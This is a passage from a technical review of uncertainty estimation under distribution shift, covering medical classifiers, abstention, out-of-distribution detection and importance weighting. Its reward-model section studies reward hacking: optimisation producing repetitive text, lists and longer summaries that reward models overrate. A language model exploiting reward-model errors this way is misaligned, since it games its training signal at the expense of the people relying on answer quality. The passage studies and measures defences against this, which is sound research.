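Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of the averaged prediction could identify shifted recordings, windows with signal artifacts, and windows on which two human scorers disagreed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target case has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-target case, so 0.5 is chance. To test rejection, they discarded windows starting with the most uncertain, recorded the error rate among the remaining windows at each stage, and averaged these rates.

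| Method | Shifted recordings | Artifacts | Scorer disagreement | Average error under rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, MAP | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| U-Sleep, SGLD | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.041 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.027 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.026 |
| CNN-GRU, MAP | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.036 |
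| CNN-GRU, MultiSWA | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.055 |
| Spindle | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.043 |

With rejection, the U-Sleep MAP network had an average error of 0.054, compared with the 0.152 it would have had if windows were discarded in random order. The ensemble halved the network's average error with rejection. Its lower error rate before any rejection explains only part of this improvement, because that rate was less than a third lower than the MAP network's.

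The best method for one purpose was often poor for another. MultiSWA on CNN-GRU was the best neural averaging method for detecting shifted recordings and artifacts, but it was no better than MAP at rejecting errors. Spindle was the best at detecting shifted recordings, although its probabilities were badly overconfident. Detection depends only on the order of the entropies, so it can work even when nearly all of them are too low. The MAP version of U-Sleep was more confident on windows with artifacts than on clean ones, so its artifact-detection score was below 0.5.

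None of the methods improved much on MAP at detecting disagreement between scorers. This makes sense if scorers disagree because the signal is ambiguous, since adding models can't resolve that ambiguity. When Sørensen and colleagues split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts, the epistemic part was generally worse at predicting scorer disagreement (0.69 for the U-Sleep ensemble, compared with 0.80 for the aleatoric part). The two parts of the U-Sleep ensemble's uncertainty detected shifted recordings about equally well, at 0.80 and 0.79, much as Abe and colleagues found on images.

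### Retinal photographs and other medical scans

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained 50-layer networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States. The networks were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, once it was severe enough for referral to an eye doctor. They then tested the networks on 2,929 photographs from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. The methods included three-member ensembles and function-space variational inference, which sets its prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights.

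| Method | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | Log-likelihood, US | Log-likelihood, India | ECE, US | ECE, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 88.6% | 86.2% | −1.27 | −2.68 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Mean-field variational | 85.7% | 84.1% | −0.91 | −1.26 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | −0.29 | −1.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Function-space variational | 89.8% | 87.6% | −0.35 | −0.72 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
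| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | −0.60 | −1.60 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6% | 88.9% | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Accuracy fell by only a few points, but the probabilities got much worse. Someone who gave every patient a 50% chance of disease would have a log-likelihood of −0.69, and on the Indian photographs only two of the twelve methods in the benchmark beat that. (Band and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which distorts the probabilities of every method, so the shift isn't to blame for all of this.)

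The AUC, a common measure of diagnostic performance, even improved for the single network, from 87.4% to 92.2%. It is the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had transferred very well.

Referring the most uncertain half of the US photographs to a doctor raised the single network's accuracy from 88.6% on all of them to 95.9% on the rest. On Indian photographs, the same referral raised accuracy only from 86.2% to 87.6%, hardly better than referring patients at random. The deep ensemble reached 92.4% on the Indian photographs, but mean-field variational inference reached 92.1% with one model, from a lower starting point of 84.1%. Most methods were also more confident on the Indian photographs than on the US ones. The AUROC for detecting the shift was 0.38 for the single network and 0.42 for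 the ensemble.

In a second test, Band and colleagues removed severe cases from training and used them as the shifted test set. All of these patients had the disease, so accuracy is the share of them that the model detected. Averaging made almost no difference, with 74.4% for the single network and 74.5% for the deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout detected 86.4%, and its log-likelihood hardly changed, from −0.29 to −0.33. It also had the lowest score at identifying these cases as unfamiliar. A low score is reasonable here because severe disease mostly looks like a more pronounced form of moderate disease, and a model that recognises it should be confident.

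Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) also found that an ensemble did worse than posterior sampling in some tests, in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks to mark organs in 3D scans and compared dropout, an ensemble of 20, and 20 posterior samples from a cyclical sampler, which restarts with a high learning rate to reach new basins. On blurred and rotated scans of the hippocampus, the ensemble made confident errors, while the sampler's uncertainty was high. The sampler was also the only method that stayed well calibrated when they blanked out parts of kidney scans. When they trained on CT scans and tested on MRI, none of the methods gave high uncertainty, and the ensemble had the lowest ECE.

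Javanbakhat and colleagues found that the ensemble members' outputs were strongly correlated, which explains the ensemble's misplaced confidence but not why the members were so similar. For the hippocampus, they trained the ensemble with a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 and the sampler with one that started at 0.1, so the training schedule may have mattered as much as the difference between sampling and optimising. The sampler also segmented heavily blurred and rotated scans less accurately than the other methods, so part of its higher uncertainty came with more errors.

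### Data that change over time

In drug discovery, the shift usually happens over time as chemists move on to new kinds of compounds. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) reports results for models trained on a pharmaceutical company's earlier measurements and tested on its later ones. For assays of how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound, where the data changed little, deep ensembles and a Bayesian neural network were the best calibrated. For assays of activity against a drug target, where the data changed more, deep ensembles did best. Performance rose and fell from one period to the next.

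A more extreme case comes from *Mutation-resolved ABL1 inhibitor resistance prediction under mutation-disjoint and temporal cross-study validation*, which predicts whether mutations in a cancer protein make it resistant to drugs. The model, which combines several predictors, was reasonably calibrated on data from the original studies. In a later study, 55 of 61 records fell into one group where the average predicted chance of resistance was 10.7%, but 76.4% of that group were resistant. The log-likelihood was −1.68, far worse than predicting 50% for every record. This looks more like the result of a change in how common resistance was, or in how the laboratories measured it, than a problem an averaging method could fix by gradually lowering its confidence.

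Models that predict their own noise level are especially vulnerable to shift. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, single networks that predicted a distribution for each response ranked their errors well on familiar data, but their uncertainty didn't respond to shift at all. Ensembles and dropout did signal the shift but ranked errors less well. An ensemble of the distribution-predicting networks could do both, but required more computation.

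### What a biased validation set hides

Researchers choose the constant in temperature scaling by minimising the average loss on a validation set:

$$T^*=\arg\min_T\;-E_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{val}}}\big[\log \text{softmax}(f(x)/T)_y\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of the network's scores. If the validation set is a random part of the training data, then $p_{\text{val}}=p_{\text{train}}$, and $T^*$ is the best constant for the training distribution. A test set split off at random has the same bias, so a low ECE on it can't reveal the error. (Recalibration methods designed for shift need deployment data or an assumption about what changed.)

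Results on familiar mice can also be misleading when choosing between methods. With CNN-GRU, SWA had a better Brier score than the deep ensemble on familiar mice (6.9 against 7.3) but a worse one on the shifted cohorts (21.2 against 18.7). With U-Sleep, the two methods were nearly tied on familiar mice but 5.5 points apart on the shifted cohorts. Someone with only the familiar recordings would have chosen SWA for CNN-GRU and seen no reason to use ten networks for U-Sleep.

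Band and colleagues tuned every method twice, once on US validation data alone and once on a mixture that included some of the Indian photographs. They used the Indian photographs only to choose settings such as the learning rate, never to train. This change alone clearly improved accuracy on the Indian test set and made referral more useful. Published comparisons therefore can't be fairly judged against each other unless the researchers state which validation data they used.

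*Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* makes the same point for models that predict a compound's activity from its structure. Models chosen by cross-validation looked reliable on a random validation set but not on compounds from later years. Removing the random validation compounds that resembled the training set reproduced only part of this drop in reliability. Splitting data by structure is therefore a useful but incomplete substitute for splitting it by date.

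### Few recordings and overlapping ensembles

Four day-long recordings contain 86,400 four-second windows, but windows from the same recording share an animal, its electrodes and a laboratory. The sample size for measuring how well a model transfers is therefore closer to four. If accuracy varied between animals with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over four of them would have a standard error of 4 points, however many windows each recording contained. The intervals that Sørensen and colleagues report cover variation between training runs on fixed test recordings, so they exclude variation between animals.

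The ABL1 study accounted for correlation within groups of mutations by resampling whole groups. It estimated the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 for one whose predictions are too extreme. The estimate was 0.44, but with only 21 groups, the interval ran from −0.50 to 4.87, which is too wide to show whether the model was overconfident.

Ensembles add a further difficulty, because few people can afford to train many independent ones. Band and colleagues trained six networks per method and drew ensembles of three from them, so two such ensembles share 1.5 members on average. As a rough model, suppose an ensemble's score is the average of a contribution from each member, with variance $\sigma^2$ between networks. Independent ensembles of $M$ networks would vary by $\sigma^2/M$, but ensembles drawn without replacement from a pool of $P$ vary by

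$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\Big(1-\frac{M}{P}\Big).$$

When ensembles of three are drawn from a pool of six networks, the variance measured across the ensembles is half the true variance. Drawing more ensembles from the same six networks doesn't help, because if the pool is unusually good, all the ensembles will look good.

Sørensen and colleagues drew ten members with replacement from a pool of 20, which distorts the spread less but leaves a typical ensemble with only about eight distinct networks. They warn that their intervals are probably too narrow. The ensemble intervals also aren't comparable with those for single networks, which describe the uncertainty of an average over five runs.

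The ensemble clearly has an advantage over a single network in Brier score, because averaging predictions can't make the score worse than the members' average, as is also true of log-likelihood. The size of the advantage is less certain. The differences between the deep ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG on U-Sleep (16.2, 16.6 and 16.5) are too small to be meaningful.

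## Acting on the estimates in abstention, shift detection and reward models

Poor calibration does most of its harm when a system uses its confidence to decide what to do next. A clinic may let a classifier handle the scans it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to a doctor. A language model may generate several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. People usually tune these decision rules on data that resemble the training set, so a biased training set affects the decisions as well as the probabilities.

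### Abstention with a fixed threshold

A selective classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analyse such classifiers through their margins. With two classes, and $\hat p$ for the probability of the predicted class, the confidence is

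$$c=\tfrac12\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

and the margin is $c$ if the prediction is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. With a threshold of $\tau$, the classifier is right on cases with a margin of $\tau$ or more, wrong on those with $-\tau$ or less, and abstains in between.

Suppose that the margins on validation data follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and that the threshold is $\tau=1$, a probability of 88%. After a shift, the mean margin is only 0.5:

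| Data | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 93.3% | 69.8% | 0.9% |
| After the shift | 69.1% | 37.5% | 17.8% |

Coverage falls by almost half, which the doctors would notice from their workload. The error rate on answered cases also rises twentyfold, but detecting that requires labels. Bringing the error rate back to 0.9% would require a threshold so high that the classifier answered about 3 cases in 100,000.

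Suppose an ensemble halves every margin after the shift. Coverage drops to 7.3% and the error rate to 8.5%, exactly as if the threshold on the single network had been doubled. A uniform drop in confidence therefore gives the same trade-off between errors and referrals as a stricter threshold. To improve that trade-off, a method has to lower its confidence more on the cases it gets wrong than on the cases it gets right. The sleep-scoring ensemble of Sørensen and colleagues seems to have done so, since it halved the average error under rejection, and MultiSWAG did about equally well. On Band and colleagues' Indian retinal photographs, an ensemble and a single mean-field network had nearly the same accuracy after referral.

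Bayesian and ensemble estimates can also lead a classifier to refer different patients. In the earlier example with the scanner's bright mark, every ensemble member gave a patient with pneumonia a 98% chance of being healthy. With a threshold of 90%, a classifier using the ensemble sends this patient home. A Bayesian classifier with a prior standard deviation of 1 gives 94% and also sends the patient home, but one with a prior standard deviation of 3 gives 75% and refers the patient. However, a wide prior can cause unnecessary referrals when the new variation is irrelevant. If a scanner adds a white border, for example, posterior samples may disagree about digits that a MAP network still reads correctly.

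Which part of the uncertainty triggers the referral also matters. In the synthetic test by Jiménez and colleagues, a deep ensemble's systematic error raised its noise estimate while its members agreed. A system that refers cases only when the members disagree would miss those errors, although the total uncertainty was high enough to flag some of them.

### Groups that abstention leaves worse off

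The normal distribution also shows how abstention can hurt a group. If a group's margins have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the odds that a prediction with confidence $m$ is right are

$$\frac{e^{-(m-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-(-m-\mu)^2/2}}=e^{2\mu m}$$

These odds rise with confidence if $\mu$ is positive and fall if it is negative. A group with $\mu=-0.5$ has an accuracy of 30.9% without abstention, 17.8% with $\tau=1$ and 8.5% with $\tau=2$. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetric margin distributions that meet a condition on their shape, abstaining more always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below.

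They then trained ordinary networks on five datasets with known shortcuts, treating each combination of label and shortcut as a group. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more. On Waterbirds, chest X-rays and toxic comments, it rose over some ranges of abstention and fell over others. It rose steadily only on MultiNLI, and slowly. Abstaining on half of all cases there raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group, compared with 77% to 95% on the second-worst.

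In the X-ray case, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It can then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, which is worrying because they are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that matches its numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spreads abstentions evenly over the groups. Suppose a classifier gets 900 cases right and 100 wrong, and a threshold leaves 600 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The reference keeps a random two thirds of the right answers and a random fifth of the wrong ones. A group with 60 right and 40 wrong would keep about 40 and 8, an accuracy of 83%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on their worst groups, because they made so many of their errors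 there with high confidence.

The results were similar whether the confidence came from a single network's output or from Monte Carlo dropout. The experiments didn't include deep ensembles, but the theory suggests when they would have the same problem. Ko and colleagues' 20-member ensemble classified only 21.8% of the CelebA minority group correctly. If its margins were roughly symmetric, abstaining would have lowered that figure further. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they trained the network to be about equally accurate on all of them, which required group labels.

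### High uncertainty and distance from the training data

People often use uncertainty to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. This can fail even with a simple classifier. Suppose a classifier has learned log-odds of $2x$ from inputs between −3 and 3. It assigns a probability of 50% to an input at 0, which is typical of the training data. An input at 10 is far outside that data but gets log-odds of 20, a probability of almost 100%. Ensemble members with slopes between 1.8 and 2.2 would all give that input nearly the same probability.

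Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment can fix this, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is correct, while detection is about whether the input came from the training distribution. For example, a network can learn to separate cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

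Their experiments found high uncertainty on some familiar images and low uncertainty on some unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network should be uncertain about the label even though the photograph is familiar. Uncertainty separated these photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on striped textures they had never seen as on ordinary ImageNet images. On average across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

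At rates like these, if 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a detector flags about 40 of them and misses the other 60. It also flags 495 familiar images, so only about one flag in 13 is correct.

Measuring distance directly doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose which features to measure it in. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had mapped dogs to nearly the same features as cats. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful feature directions improved a standard distance measure by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images. Estimating the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs isn't enough either, because the odds that $x$ came from elsewhere depend on $p(x\mid\text{elsewhere})/p(x)$,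 and the training data provide no information about the numerator.

### How the prior decides what happens far from the data

Epistemic uncertainty seems better suited to detecting shift, since models that agree near the data might disagree far from it. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that whether they do depends on the prior over functions. In its simplest case, the prior allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out one, no uncertainty remains, even for inputs far from the data.

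For a more realistic case they use Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions and allow exact Bayesian inference. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. With training inputs $X$, their kernel matrix $K$ and noise variance $s^2$, the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*,x_*)-k(x_*,X)\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,k(X,x_*)$$

The second term is the reduction in uncertainty due to the data. Suppose there are 100 training points, all at $x=1$, with a noise variance of 0.01. The kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ decays with distance, so the reduction shrinks as $x_*$ moves away from the data. The posterior standard deviation is 0.01 at $x=1$, 0.80 at $x=2$ and 1.00 at $x=4$, which is its full prior value. With the kernel $xx'$, which describes straight lines through the origin, the figures are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Both models use exact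 Bayesian inference, but only the first kernel gives high uncertainty far from the data.

Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, with a kernel that depends on the architecture and the prior on the weights. D'Angelo and Henning found that for ReLU networks, which are common, this kernel doesn't behave like a measure of distance, and the uncertainty didn't follow the density of the training inputs. Networks with cosine units did much better. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave the same patterns, so crude approximation doesn't explain these patterns. Changing the scale of the weight prior also drastically changed the uncertainty far from the data, even though both versions fitted the data well.

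Most of these demonstrations have one or two input dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning used images instead. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 examples of two digits and found that its uncertainty was much lower for one picture of clothing than for one real test digit. They picked the clothing image with the lowest uncertainty and the digit with the highest, so the result proves that the ranges overlap but not that such mix-ups are common.

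They also describe a case in which the more accurate model is worse at detecting inputs far from the training data. On data from a periodic function, a prior on periodic functions had about half the test error of the distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian criterion for choosing a model. But the periodic model is also confident far outside the data, so that criterion would select the worse detector.

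Li and colleagues argue that Bayesian detection of unfamiliar inputs should get worse as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior narrows to a single model. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to three classes and found that its detection approached that of the MAP solution as the training set grew. The argument is convincing for the last layer, whose input features all vary in training, but it is too strong for whole networks, because the weight on a pixel that is always black keeps its prior distribution however many images the network is trained on. The argument fits an ensemble trained with weight decay better, because weight decay pulls such weights close to zero in its members.

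Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the system should cope with a shift or report it. A good classifier of noisy scans should stay confident on them, but that confidence makes it a poor detector of noise. In one of their tests, training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outside images lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on shifted images of the familiar classes. Uncertainty did separate the shifted sleep recordings fairly well, but we can't assume the same for untested shifts.

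### Optimising against a reward model

In abstention and detection, the shift comes from outside the system. With reward models, the system causes it. A reward model is a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs of answers that people have compared, and training fits

$$p(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Developers then use the score to improve a language model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model $\pi$ itself to maximise

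$$E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. Both procedures favour answers with high scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the optimisation, the more it favours overrated answers, which tend to be unlike those that people compared. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, give an extreme example in which training produced an answer that mostly repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model gave it 7.1, and a larger reference model gave it −0.9.

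Averaging several reward models removes only part of the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad E[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

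where disagreement is the variance of the scores across models, after removing any constant offsets between them. When a system picks the best of $K$ answers, the average amount by which it overrates the winner is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error if the errors are Gaussian. With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and 64 answers, this limit is 2.88 for one model, 2.23 for five and 2.04 for infinitely many. With $\rho=1$ the disagreement is zero and averaging achieves nothing.

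Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, just as disagreement can't reveal bias, so some outside measure of quality is necessary. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that if the ensemble members share a bias, adding more members brings the trained language model closer to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward.

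### Ensembles with different pre-training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ from each other. They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies differed in their random starting weights and in the sample of text they saw. Each copy was then fine-tuned five separate times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pre-training ensemble" combines five reward models, each from a different copy, and a "fine-tuning ensemble" combines five from the same copy.

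The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out preference data. For the largest size on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when scoring summaries that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pre-training gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, which removes about a ninth of the apparent gain. Models with different pre-training gave them 2.35, which removes about a quarter.

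The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original model. The ensembles use the mean score. The system chose from 64 summaries, or from 32 replies in the Helpfulness task, which uses conversations with an assistant.

| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pre-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
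| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those data, as a judge. Its judgments also favored pre-training ensembles on summaries, but on Helpfulness the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly.

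Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its starting point, and the differences grow. These are the larger model's average scores on Helpfulness after training against the smallest reward models:

| Reward model | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pre-training ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

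The choice of reward model hardly matters when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, performance falls to almost nothing with the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble, and declines from its best value even with the pre-training ensemble.

Penalizing disagreement among the ensemble members helped little. Subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean changed the result from 90.0% to 89.5% for the largest pre-training ensemble on TL;DR, and from 72.1% to 73.1% for the smallest. This is probably because the members agreed on the worst errors. After training on Helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on TL;DR, while in a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes in length, and most rewarded the lists.

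Afrin and Shihab's own small test gave a similar result. They used five existing reward models to choose among a weak language model's 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The average of all five picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. It beat the single models by 2.8 percentage points on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No weighting scheme, including one that penalised disagreement, clearly beat the plain average.

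### Bayesian reward models

Yang and colleagues tried a Bayesian alternative. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model with LoRA and fitted a Laplace approximation to the posterior of the LoRA weights. The variance of a score is then

$$\Lambda(x,y)=g^\top\Sigma\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to those weights and $\Sigma$ is their posterior covariance. They subtracted a multiple of $\Lambda$ or of its square root from the score, so that an answer needs a high score and a small variance to win. A reference model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 answers.

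As the number of answers grew, the single model's choices eventually got worse according to the reference model, and the Laplace penalty reduced this decline. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds also clearly beat the single model, and a Laplace penalty on each member improved it further. The plots compare a single model with and without the penalty, and an ensemble with and without it, so they are good evidence that local spread improves an ensemble but not that it can replace one.

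This result is hard to compare with that of Eisenstein and colleagues for several reasons. Yang and colleagues' reward model was less than a third the size of the smallest T5 model. Its labels came from the same reference model that judged the outcome, so any bias in the labels was also present in the evaluation and wasn't counted as an error. The Laplace approximation also assigns no uncertainty to the pre-trained weights, and variation in those weights helped most in the T5 experiments.

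*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the two families more evenly. It tests ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA corrections, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian linear output layer, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each method gives every answer an interval, and a preference counts as confident only if the two answers' intervals don't overlap, which is in effect a rule for abstaining. The Bayesian layer had the best score in most settings, but an ensemble of output networks beat it on one of the three training sets. Starting from a network already tuned as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. These tests used a fixed benchmark, without optimisation against the scores, so the ranking may not hold for the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

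Other recent work changes what the reward model outputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for predicting a distribution of rewards and deriving the penalty from it. If the distribution is Gaussian, guarding against the worst case with a KL penalty gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the form Yang and colleagues used. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that updates a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied at test time.

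A penalty of this kind works only if the variance is large where the score is wrong. In *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian layer, the variance of an answer with features $z$ is $z^\top H^{-1}z$, with

$$H=\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is now the precision of the prior. (A full Laplace approximation would also multiply each pair's term by a weight of at most 0.25, but *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation.) If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight keeps the full prior variance, like the weight on a black pixel. The ensemble of output networks gets a similar effect because its training pulls the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero.

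List formatting doesn't fall into this gap. If 8% of answers are lists, and the two answers in each pair are independent in this respect, about 3,200 of the 22,000 Helpfulness training pairs contain exactly one list. A separate weight for lists would then have a posterior standard deviation of about 0.02. The Bayesian layer would assign almost no uncertainty to the reward for a list, so the penalty would not stop a language model from turning half its answers into lists.

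## Correcting for a known or suspected bias

The training data alone can't reveal most of the biases described so far, so correcting for them requires information from elsewhere. The EmpCov prior relies on the assumption that new variation is noise, DivDis uses unlabelled images from deployment, and group-aware priors use group labels. Other corrections use the distribution of deployment inputs, the rate at which cases entered the dataset, or labels collected after the shift.

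### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira (2000), corrects for covariate shift. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in deployment:

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},\qquad E_{\text{train}}\big[r(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big]=E_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

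where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The equality holds if $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions and every deployment input could also have occurred in training. Estimating $r$ takes a sample of deployment inputs but no labels.

The weights matter most when the model is misspecified. For example, the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is $y=x-\tfrac16$. Suppose that deployment inputs stay in this range but have density $10x^9$, so that nine in ten are above 0.79. The unweighted line has an average squared misfit of 0.0117 on the deployment inputs. With the weights $r(x)=10x^9$, the best line becomes $y=1.69x-0.71$, and the misfit falls to 0.0001. A model with an $x^2$ term would gain nothing from the weights, because with enough data it would fit the true curve either way.

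Large weights also make the fit depend on a few examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{E_{\text{train}}[r^2]},$$

which is 1,900 for 10,000 points in the example. The same second moment, $E_{\text{train}}[r^2]$, controls the variance of the weighted loss, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows for bounded losses. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) adds that guarantees for weighted methods require it to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't.

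The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each has shifted by half a standard deviation. Then 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of 7,788 with one feature, 821 with ten and less than one with 40. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting.

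Shimodaira also proposed flattening the weights to $r(x)^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example with ten features, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives the right weights for a shift half as large and raises the effective sample size from 821 to 5,353. The best exponent depends on the size of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification, none of which the user usually knows. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages models across exponents, because choosing a single exponent ignores the uncertainty about which is best.

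An ensemble can use the weights by training each member to minimise the weighted loss, and a Bayesian posterior can use them by raising each example's likelihood to the power $r(x_i)$. But the weighted posterior is too narrow, because an example with weight 10 counts as ten independent observations. For a simple average with constant noise, the posterior's standard deviation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{n/n_{\text{eff}}}$, or 3.5 with the ten shifted features. Rescaling the weights to add up to $n_{\text{eff}}$ fixes this. In an ensemble, the weights matter only as far as regularisation or early stopping keeps the networks from fitting every training label perfectly, because a perfect fit has the lowest possible loss whatever the weights are.

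### Modelling how cases were selected

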